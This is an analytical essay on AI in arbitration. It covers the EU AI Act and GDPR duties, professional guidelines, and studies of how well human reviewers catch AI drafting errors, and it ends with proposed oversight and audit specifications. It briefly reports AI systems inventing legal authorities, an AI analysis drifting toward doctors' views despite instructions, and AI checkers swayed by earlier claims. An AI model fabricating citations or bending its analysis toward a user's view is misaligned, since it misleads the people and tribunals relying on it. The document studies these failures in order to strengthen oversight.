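Organisations and professionals that use a high-risk system have their own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and report the problem.

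"Support" could reasonably include enough time. An arbitrator with five business days and a small fee may have the authority to reverse a draft but too little time to work out whether she should. A regulator could use the word to challenge an unrealistic timetable, though none has yet read it that way.

### Who is responsible for a drafting system

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

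The American Arbitration Association is probably the provider of the AI Arbitrator because it offers the system under its own name, although other companies helped build it. The association would therefore have to design the system for human oversight and assess the system's compliance.

The deployer is harder to identify. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that arbitrators who use AI professionally are deployers. That fits an arbitrator who buys her own drafting tool, but the AI Arbitrator's human reviewer works on the association's platform, under its deadlines, after its software has selected her. If she were the only deployer, she would be responsible for arranging her own oversight. The association seems to have at least as much authority over the system as she does, so a regulator might treat both as deployers.

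The Commission's draft may have put too much responsibility on arbitral institutions, because it counts them among the "bodies" that resolve disputes. Sixteen organisations, including the ICC and the American Arbitration Association's international division, objected in a joint letter in July 2026 (International arbitration institutions, 2026). They argued that institutions administer cases while tribunals decide them, and that the Commission had already excluded court administrators, who have an equivalent role. They asked the Commission to apply point 8(a) only to AI used by a tribunal, or on its behalf, in deciding the case.

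Their argument is sound for software that calculates fees or sends out documents. It would not exempt the AI Arbitrator, which is supplied by an institution but analyses the merits on the tribunal's behalf. Appleton (2026), in *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter*, was more supportive of the draft and agreed that arbitration should be classed as high-risk.

An arbitrator who drafts awards with an ordinary chatbot could take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which apply to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. On a strict reading, she would need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a product she did not build and cannot inspect. It is unclear whether merely using a chatbot for a new task changes its intended purpose. A sensible regulator would probably hesitate to impose these duties on her, but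 the possibility gives arbitrators a reason to use tools made for drafting awards.

The Act applies to deployers in the EU, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is "used in the Union". It does not cover the drywall dispute in Ohio. In the refrigeration dispute, an arbitrator in Singapore might use AI to draft an award that she sends to the manufacturer in Denmark. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog post, the Commission's draft does not explain whether a party's location in the EU, or the possibility of enforcing an award there, is enough for the Act to apply.

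### Ranking tools and access to work

Point 8(a) probably does not cover software that ranks arbitrators, because the software does not analyse the dispute. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a program that assigns cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays as purely administrative. This suggests that the Commission would not apply point 8(a) to a tool like Panelist Search. The Commission's position seems too relaxed after Poland's experience with its allocation program, and the comparison with arbitration is imperfect because arbitrators compete for paid appointments.

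Point 4 of Annex III, on employment and "access to self-employment", is a better fit. It covers AI used to recruit or select people, including by evaluating candidates. The Commission's draft applies it to freelancers and independent professionals as well as employees. Its examples include a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers and an agency that searches CV databases for people who match its criteria and produces a shortlist. The second example closely resembles what the American Arbitration Association's case managers do with Panelist Search. A shortlist is enough to bring a system under point 4 if it appreciably influences the choice, even when a person can override it.

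The best-known case on arbitrators' employment status is *Jivraj v Hashwani*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011. Two businessmen had agreed that any arbitrator must belong to the Ismaili community, a branch of Shia Islam. One of them later appointed a retired judge who was not Ismaili and argued that the requirement broke the law against religious discrimination in employment. The court upheld the requirement, holding that arbitrators are independent service providers, not employees, and do not work under the parties' direction.

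A tool that ranks arbitrators is more likely than not to be high-risk under point 4. *Jivraj* does not take such tools outside that entry, since the Act names self-employment separately. If anything, it places arbitrators in the group that the entry covers. The best opposing argument is that the Commission's draft refers in places to self-employed people "in a situation comparable to workers", and a retired judge who accepts two appointments a year is hardly comparable to a delivery rider. But the draft's broader examples do not depend on the person's pay or vulnerability. The high-risk classification is still an inference, because the draft does not mention the selection of arbitrators and a British judgment does not bind EU courts.

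A law firm that uses an AI tool to rank candidates for arbitrator might also be a deployer under point 4. The Commission exempts parties' lawyers from point 8(a) because they do not act for the court, but that reason is irrelevant to how they select an arbitrator.

The Act exempts some simple tools that would otherwise be high-risk. The Commission's examples include software that confirms a lawyer's bar membership or organises CVs in a searchable database. A conflict checker that only lists known links might also qualify, but one that gives each candidate a risk score probably would not. Mishcon de Reya quotes a rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, so software that predicts how an arbitrator will rule could not use the exemption. A lottery like FINRA's seems to fall outside the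 Act, because people write all its rules and it does not evaluate anyone.

If point 4 applies, most of the individual protection goes to the arbitrators. The institution would have to tell the people on its roster that it uses the tool on them. The parties have a strong interest in who is listed, but point 4 exists to protect people looking for work, so it would help the parties only indirectly, through better testing and oversight. Unlike the mock hearing's four safeguards, the Act would not require an official to explain in writing why she followed the ranking.

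### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

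In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union's decision in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) made it harder for an institution to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every list. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

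The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have to.

Suppose an institution's tool proposes 15 names for each list, and its case managers send out the list unchanged in 970 of 1,000 cases. An arbitrator whom the tool keeps leaving out could rely on *SCHUFA* to argue that the software makes the decision. The Court did not set a percentage, and 97% agreement might mean only that the tool is good and the case managers carefully confirm its choices. But the institution's position would be weak if the case managers approved most lists within seconds or had no authority to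 add names. European data protection authorities have long required human involvement to be meaningful, which means the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the power to change the outcome.

The arbitrator would also have to show a significant effect. Being left off one list probably is not enough when only one person can get the appointment, but being left off every list for two years might be, especially for someone who earns much of her income from that institution. No reported ruling seems to have applied *SCHUFA* to the selection of arbitrators.

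*SCHUFA* is also relevant to a data company that sells scores to institutions, because the case concerned the supplier of a score rather than the bank that used it. If institutions strongly rely on the company's ranking, the company may be making the automated decision.

People subject to such decisions have a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in understandable terms, how the procedure had actually used her data to produce the result. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be useful to explain how far a change in the data would have altered the outcome.

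This works well for the earlier example of three candidates. With weights of 60/20/20, candidate A came last with 0.72 because of an availability score of only 0.4. An institution could tell A that an availability score of 0.7 would have raised the total to 0.78 and put A first. This kind of explanation is harder to produce for embeddings, but the institution could change one passage of the résumé and run the search again.

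Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain their scores. Under the 2025 ruling, they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person scored may see. An institution therefore could not reject every request just by calling its weights confidential.

This right under the GDPR applies only if the decision is automated. If a case manager really chooses the names herself, an arbitrator may have no right to an explanation of how the software influenced her. The AI Act would partly fill this gap from December 2027. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* describes a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if a human made it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected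 must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 86, a consumer who lost after an arbitrator relied on an AI draft might also ask what the software had contributed. The arbitrator's answer could reveal deliberations that many laws keep secret, and the Act does not explain how to reconcile the consumer's request with that secrecy.

Consumers in the EU will get more direct protection from 2025 amendments to the directive on consumer dispute resolution. According to the European Commission, dispute resolution bodies covered by the directive must tell the parties when they automate part of the decision-making, and the parties can then request a human review of the outcome. This applies to simple programs as well as AI, so a body cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is not AI. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so neither company in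 the refrigeration dispute could use it to demand a human decision.

### How the professional rules compare

Arbitration bodies have mostly written guidance for the people who use the tools. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional association based in London, published a guideline in 2025. The American Arbitration Association has its AAAi Standards and separate guidance for arbitrators. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm issued a short guide in 2024. For courts, UNESCO published guidelines in 2025, and India's Supreme Court issued draft regulations in June 2026.

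They differ more on permitted uses and disclosure than on the other two points:

| Rules | Permitted uses | Disclosure | Verification | Non-delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIArb | Uses that improve the process | Arbitrators should consult the parties | Arbitrators check the output independently | Arbitrators keep the decision and full responsibility |
| American Arbitration Association | Broadly encouraged | When AI materially affects the process or reasoning | Arbitrators check accuracy | Arbitrators use their own judgement |
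| SCC | No fixed list | Encouraged when AI helps analyse facts or law | Human review of the output | Tribunals must not delegate the decision |
| India's draft | Listed uses, with written approval | Lawyers must disclose AI use to the court | Human verification of listed uses | Judges alone decide facts and law |
| UNESCO | Support for judicial work | Courts should be open about their use | Users check reliability | People make the decisions |

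Suppose the arbitrator in the refrigeration case wants software to summarise the four thousand pages of maintenance logs. Under the CIArb guideline, she should raise this with the parties first and refrain if they object. The SCC would encourage her to disclose her use of the software if the summary interprets the evidence. Under the American guidance, she would have to judge whether the summary materially affects her reasoning, which she may not know until she has read it. The CIArb approach is the safest for the award because the parties can object before the software has influenced anyone, but it also lets one party veto a harmless tool.

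None of the verification rules specifies how much of the original evidence a human arbitrator must read. Checking what a summary includes does not show her what it omits, and the same is true of checking the AI Arbitrator's citations.

India's draft is the strictest. Its 57 regulations would allow uses such as transcription, translation and legal research only with prior written approval, according to Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. Judges could not excuse a mistake by blaming a hallucination or an opaque system. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* (2026) reports that lawyers would have to tell the court when they use AI to prepare pleadings or evidence.

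DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) describes a ban on "black box" systems wherever they may affect personal liberty or legal rights. The ban may be too broad, because almost every court case affects legal rights and nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer. Taken literally, it would leave little room for the AI legal research that the draft regulations permit elsewhere.

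The draft covers courts, including tribunals and statutory commissions, but does not seem designed for private arbitration. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026) argues against copying it wholesale, because a court controls its judges, staff and systems, while arbitration divides these roles among arbitrators, institutions and the parties' lawyers. The post still credits the draft with raising the question of where assistance ends and adjudication begins, which arbitration guidelines answer only in general terms.

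A list of permitted tasks cannot fully answer that question, as the example of damages shows. The same post cites a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case in which 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, costs and interest, and attributes this to the task being arithmetic. Adding interest to €150,000 is arithmetic, but deciding whether the distributor's lost sales count as damage, and over what period, is a judgement that can change the award more than any of the arithmetic does. A rule that simply permits "calculation" could let software make that judgement too.

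### Which rules bind, and what happens after a breach

The EU regulations have direct legal force. A provider or deployer that breaks the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher. Violations of Article 22 of the GDPR carry a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of turnover, and people who suffer harm can claim compensation.

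Neither regulation provides that an arbitrator's breach invalidates the award. A losing party in the EU might argue that enforcing the award would offend public policy. In *Eco Swiss* (1999), the Court of Justice accepted this kind of argument for competition law, holding that national courts that annul awards on public policy grounds must also annul awards that breach competition law. It is unclear whether the AI Act's oversight rules are equally fundamental. Missing logs seem a poor reason to annul an otherwise sound award, while a system that nobody could override would be a much stronger reason.

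UNESCO's guidelines are not binding, and India's draft will have no force until the courts formally adopt it. IndiaLaw's *Human Primacy in the Age of Algorithms* (2026) says each High Court may choose its own adoption date. However, India's Supreme Court has already applied the main principle. On July 2, 2026, it held that AI may only aid adjudication, and condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent".

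The arbitration guidelines are voluntary, but parties can agree to make them binding. The CIArb guideline includes a model agreement and a model procedural order for this purpose. If the refrigeration companies agree that the arbitrator must disclose any AI summary of the evidence, and she secretly uses one, the losing party can seek annulment on the ground that she departed from the agreed procedure. The Quebec court relied on a similar ground even though no written AI rule applied to the arbitrator.

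Without such an agreement, an institution can do little once she has signed the award except stop appointing her.

Lawyers face more immediate consequences in court. In December 2025 a court in Abu Dhabi ordered a law firm to pay AED 282,508, about $77,000, for citing authorities that AI had invented, partly because the other side had wasted time looking for them. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog post that reports the order, confidentiality could keep such misconduct in arbitration from becoming public. An arbitrator can also order a party to pay costs, but the next opponent of that party's law firm may never learn of the order.

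## Whether human review corrects the machine's errors

Most rules on human oversight assume that a person who checks a machine's draft will improve it. Whether she does depends on three numbers. Suppose a share e of drafts is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of these but spoils a share f of the sound ones. The share of awards that are wrong after her review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical example, a system drafts 1,000 awards and gets 80 of them wrong (e = 8%). The arbitrators who review the drafts introduce errors into 3% of the sound ones (f = 3%), or about 28. If they correct half of the wrong drafts (c = 50%), 40 of the original errors remain alongside the 28 new ones, and the error rate falls from 8% to about 6.8%. If they correct only a quarter, 60 of the original errors remain and the rate rises to about 8.8%, which is worse than signing every draft unread. Review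 leaves the error rate unchanged when c equals (1 − e)f / e, or about 35%.

The more accurate the machine's drafts are, the harder it is for human review to improve them. If only 2% of drafts were wrong and arbitrators still introduced errors into 3% of the correct ones, 2.9% of awards would be wrong even if the arbitrators caught every machine error, compared with 2% without review.

The formula treats every draft as either right or wrong. This works better for an overlooked exhibit or a miscalculated sum than for a dispute on which good arbitrators disagree. The formula also compares reviewed drafts only with unreviewed ones, while the parties may want a comparison with the decisions of an arbitrator working without AI.

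### Reviewers of court files

Courts can grant a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant to help a Los Angeles court check such claims by debt buyers. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendation on each of seven legal requirements, with quotations from the file. This group was right 5.3 percentage points more often than the other and took 26% less time per requirement.

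Across the seven requirements, the students alone were right 88.4% of the time on average, the assistant alone 92.7%, and the students with the assistant 93.7%. Students using the assistant did better than either alone on six of the requirements, but their advantage over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the average improved by only one point, so they must also have overruled it in roughly 3% or more of the decisions it had got right. The invented value of f is therefore plausible, even for newly trained reviewers with the evidence in front of them. Most of these requirements were also facts that a reader can look up, such as the date of the last payment. It is harder to check whether the general contractor in the drywall dispute gave up its right to a signed change order.

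A much larger experiment with judges did not measure c or f. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into groups with and without JudgeGPT, an assistant built for their courts. A court where a typical share of judges had both the tool and training in it resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals are weak evidence of fewer mistakes, because people appeal only if they suspect a mistake and can afford to. The judges also used the tool mainly for legal research and help with writing, not to produce whole decisions for them to check.

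Judges sometimes miss AI errors. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants found invented quotations and allegations in them, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*.

### Doctors and teachers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered, saw an AI answer with its sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

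The published counts also show how well the physicians reviewed the AI's answers. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of these, so c was about 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, so f was about 10%. Although the AI's advice helped the physicians, their review raised the error rate from 12.5% for the AI alone to 17.4%.

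Reviewers can do much worse when a system they have just come to trust makes a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists read 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

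That design was close to a trap, and trials of real systems are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and its errors misled pathologists in only 12 of them, by the strictest definition of "misled". In another trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses. The trial found that the cardiologists usually caught these hallucinations, but they could not report any they missed.

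Reviewers may leave an error in place even when the right answer is obvious. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, which made the fair grade easy to see. It was 8 in one version, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 in the other, so the 5 was too lenient. When the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's, teachers still missed the fair grade by about 1.4 points on average, nearly half of the original error. The gap was 22% larger when the label attributed the harsh grade to an AI. For the lenient grade, the label made no significant difference.

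Every teacher saw an earlier grade when grading the exercise, so part of the gap may reflect the teachers' own ideas about marking. If arbitrators behave similarly, though, they may be less likely to correct a draft that wrongly rejects a claim than one that is too generous.

### Judges with risk scores

Researchers studied human oversight in courts long before AI could draft an award. Many American judges receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear for trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, found little sign that judges relied on the scores too much. In the first randomised field trial, which covered nearly 1,900 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

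Judges also varied in how well they used their discretion to disagree with the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict how they would behave.

The reassuring results on risk scores may not apply to arbitrators who review draft awards. A judge who receives a risk score must still make and explain the decision, but a draft award already contains a proposed decision and most of the explanation, and accepting it takes less effort than replacing it.

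Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine that evidence.

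Experiments on public opinion support his concern about legitimacy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but adding a human reviewer removed the difference overall, even when the reviewer did very little. An institution could therefore win the parties' trust with a reviewer who corrects almost nothing.

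Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds a similar weakness in New York's court rules on AI. Lawyers must review AI-assisted filings carefully, but they lack evidence on how often the tools fail at legal work and how easily a reviewer can detect the failures.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause of automation bias is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews themselves. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. In the drywall dispute, an arbitrator who first reads a draft about the missing signature may treat the records of the earlier payments as background.

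Lack of time is another reason reviewers fail to correct errors. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment, while the research assistants who audited the same kind of file took 14. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. In a newsroom studied in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), 11 of 15 major errors came from an AI tool, and the journalists who used it had not corrected them. An arbitrator on a fixed fee has a further reason to hurry, because she earns nothing more for extra checking and the parties bear the consequences of her mistakes.

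Convincing reasons and citations can also make a reviewer less critical. When physicians in Chanda's experiment had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large. The citations in the AI Arbitrator's drafts may likewise make a bad inference from a genuine quotation more persuasive.

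Reviewers may also expect more blame for departing from the machine than for following it. An arbitrator who follows a wrong draft can point out that the institution tested the system, but if she changes a sound draft, she alone is responsible for the mistake. Goulas and colleagues found some support for a related effect among teachers. Those who thought the AI grader was responsible for its grades were more inclined to let a harsh grade stand. But the teachers gave these opinions after grading, so they may have been justifying their decisions.

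Rare errors are especially easy to miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises research on visual search showing that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. An arbitrator who has approved forty sound drafts in a row may likewise check less of the next one and decide sooner that it has no errors.

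Green also warns that reviewers may lose the skill they need over time. An arbitrator who mostly edits drafts could plausibly get worse at building a decision from raw evidence. Most of the experiments here lasted a few hours, so they cannot show whether this happens.

People can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore miss errors by making too little effort and still spoil sound drafts by trusting their own judgment too much.

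### Compared with people working alone

Human decisions without AI also contain many errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% were for too much money, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. A system of review that performs poorly compared with a perfect judge may still be better than a court with four minutes for each case.

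Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, made the comparison with 70 American doctors who worked on difficult diagnoses. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others had to record their own before they consulted it. Together with the two studies described above, the scores were:

| Study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues, default judgments | 88% | 93% | 94% |
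| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |

In all three studies, people did better with AI than without it. Only the default-judgment reviewers scored higher than the AI alone, and that difference could be due to chance. But in a trial with medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, the students with a language model outperformed both the unaided students and the model alone.

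Combining a person with software can help most when the person knows something the software does not. In the radiology experiment, radiologists performed better when given extra information about the patient, but not when given AI predictions. The AI Arbitrator's reviewer may consider only what the parties submitted, which the software has also processed. She can add mainly her knowledge of the trade and a different way of reading the same file.

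### Remedies for the reviewer

The most obvious defence against anchoring, having the arbitrator form her own view before she sees the draft, showed no benefit when Everett's trial tested the same order with doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better.

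However, the AI in that trial was usually right, so anything that made doctors defer to it was likely to raise their scores. A fair test of the remedy would include enough wrong drafts to show whether independent reviewers catch more of them. In one version of the trial, the AI saw the doctors' answers, and its analysis seemed to drift towards theirs even though it was told to analyse the case independently. An arbitrator should therefore not show the drafting software her provisional view.

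She should also check the evidence independently, and what she checks may matter more than how much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who supervised an AI coding agent fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They did not check more often in the second round, but they chose their checks better and understood more of the results. In the invented example at the start of this section, the same improvement in c would make review useful instead of harmful. For a draft award, a well-chosen check would begin with the exhibits the draft does not cite.

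A clearer display does not necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant passages of a complaint saved 30% of their time without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

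Institutions can also tell reviewers how often the system fails. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The warning has to be accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told an AI reviewer that 3% of the items in a draft were wrong when the true figure was 30%, and the reviewer looked up about seven fewer items per draft. People may react differently, but a reassuringly low error rate from an old version of the software could also lead them to check less.

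Another remedy is to make arbitrators record their reasons for following the draft as well as for departing from it. If only departures need an explanation, following the draft is easier. No experiment seems to have tested this remedy on arbitrators or judges, and the reasons will be worthless if the arbitrator asks the same software to write them. A short note on the strongest evidence for the losing side would be harder to write without reading the file.

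### Planted errors and override rates

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners frequent feedback, and measures how many they find. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard need further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

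*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes the same idea for users of AI, who would sometimes receive AI drafts containing deliberate mistakes. Planting mistakes in a live arbitration would be reckless, because a party could lose its claim if the arbitrator missed one, and a court would probably not correct it. An institution could instead plant them in closed cases with the names changed, and mix these with an arbitrator's real work.

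This would measure c more precisely for a group than for one person. If an arbitrator catches five of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If 17 arbitrators review six planted errors each and catch half of the 102, the group's rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The exercise should also include drafts without errors, because otherwise an arbitrator could get a perfect score by changing everything.

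Institutions can more easily track how often arbitrators override the software, but this figure alone does not prove good review. Suppose A and B each review 1,000 drafts, of which 80 are wrong, and each changes the result in 68:

| Arbitrator | Wrong drafts corrected | Sound drafts spoiled | Wrong awards after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| B | 8 | 60 | 132 |

Their override rates are identical, but B leaves almost twice as many wrong awards uncorrected. A low rate is just as ambiguous, as the earlier example of a 2% reversal rate showed. A sudden change is still worth investigating, because an arbitrator whose rate drops from 7% to 1% while the software stays the same may have stopped reading carefully.

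To interpret the overrides, the institution needs other arbitrators to decide a sample of the same files without seeing the draft, as suggested earlier for the AI Arbitrator. The sample has to be large, because finding no wrong award in 50 files would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 6%.

An appeal to a fresh human reviewer corrects errors only for people who appeal. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, and many of those who don't respond would probably not appeal a wrong judgment either. Parties who never see the AI's draft also have little evidence that an appeal is worth the cost. Appeals are therefore useful as an addition to sampling, which finds errors whether or not anyone complains.

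### Using AI to check AI

Software can search a long draft for mistakes more cheaply than a second arbitrator can. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

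Omissions, such as leaving out the issue of the earlier payments, are also the errors that a human reviewer of a draft award is likely to miss. A checker that reads only the draft has little chance of noticing them. It should first list the issues and important exhibits from the parties' submissions, then compare that list with the draft.

False alarms take up a reviewer's time and may lead her to make a sound draft worse. Litvak did not measure them, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) did. Its checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. In a separate set of 60 papers, it reported 316 mistakes, of which human researchers confirmed 263, so about one warning in six was false.

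Earlier findings can sway AI checkers too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence directly. A checker should therefore not be told that the drafting system or the arbitrator has already approved a finding. It should also run on a different model from the drafting system, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

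### A specification for two cases

The arrangements below combine the remedies for a tool that ranks arbitrators and a tool that drafts awards. The times are suggestions, because no experiment has established the right ones.

| | Ranked list of arbitrators | Draft award |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A case manager who can add and remove names | An arbitrator who knows the trade and can reach any result |
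| What they see first | The parties' requirements and 20 résumés in random order, without scores | The submissions and exhibits, without the draft |
| What they see next | The ranking, its weights and any warnings about conflicts | The draft, the system's measured error rates, the uncited exhibits and the AI checker's warnings |
| How long they have | Two minutes per résumé, or 40 minutes | Two minutes per page of the file, plus 90 minutes for the draft |
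| What the institution logs | The software version, the full ranking, the choices before and after seeing it, and the reasons | The software version, the provisional and final results, the exhibits opened, and the reasons on each issue |
| Who audits | An outside auditor, every year and after each major update | Other arbitrators who decide a random sample of files, supervised by an outside auditor |

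The ranked list of 20 résumés would contain the tool's top 15 and five that the software drew at random from qualified people ranked lower. The case manager would pick 15 before seeing the scores. If she chose at random, she would pick about four of the five added candidates on average. If case managers regularly pick that many, they see little difference between the tool's top 15 and the others. If they then switch to the tool's 15 as soon as they see the ranking, they are deferring to it.

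A forty-minute review takes about as long as the American Arbitration Association's case managers needed before they had Panelist Search, so the tool might find better candidates but would save hardly any time. An institution that wants to save time could use the full review for one list in ten and a shorter one for the rest.

The arbitrator writes a provisional result and a sentence of reasons on each issue before the platform shows her the draft award. A 100-page file would take her just under five hours and cost about $1,930 at $400 an hour. That fits within the AI Arbitrator's $2,500 fee if the association keeps less than $600. A 300-page file would cost about $4,600, so the institution would have to charge more, limit file size, or admit that the arbitrator will not read the whole file.

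The log of the arbitrator's work would stay sealed because it reveals her deliberations, but the auditor could use it to calculate c and f across all arbitrators. Other arbitrators should receive the sampled files before the institution issues the award, while the original arbitrator can still correct a mistake. The parties would have to learn of this beforehand from the rules, since some laws forbid an arbitrator to discuss a pending decision with outsiders.

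The institution should publish the results for each version of the software. It should also announce in advance which results would make it withdraw the tool, because it will have a commercial reason to explain away a bad audit.
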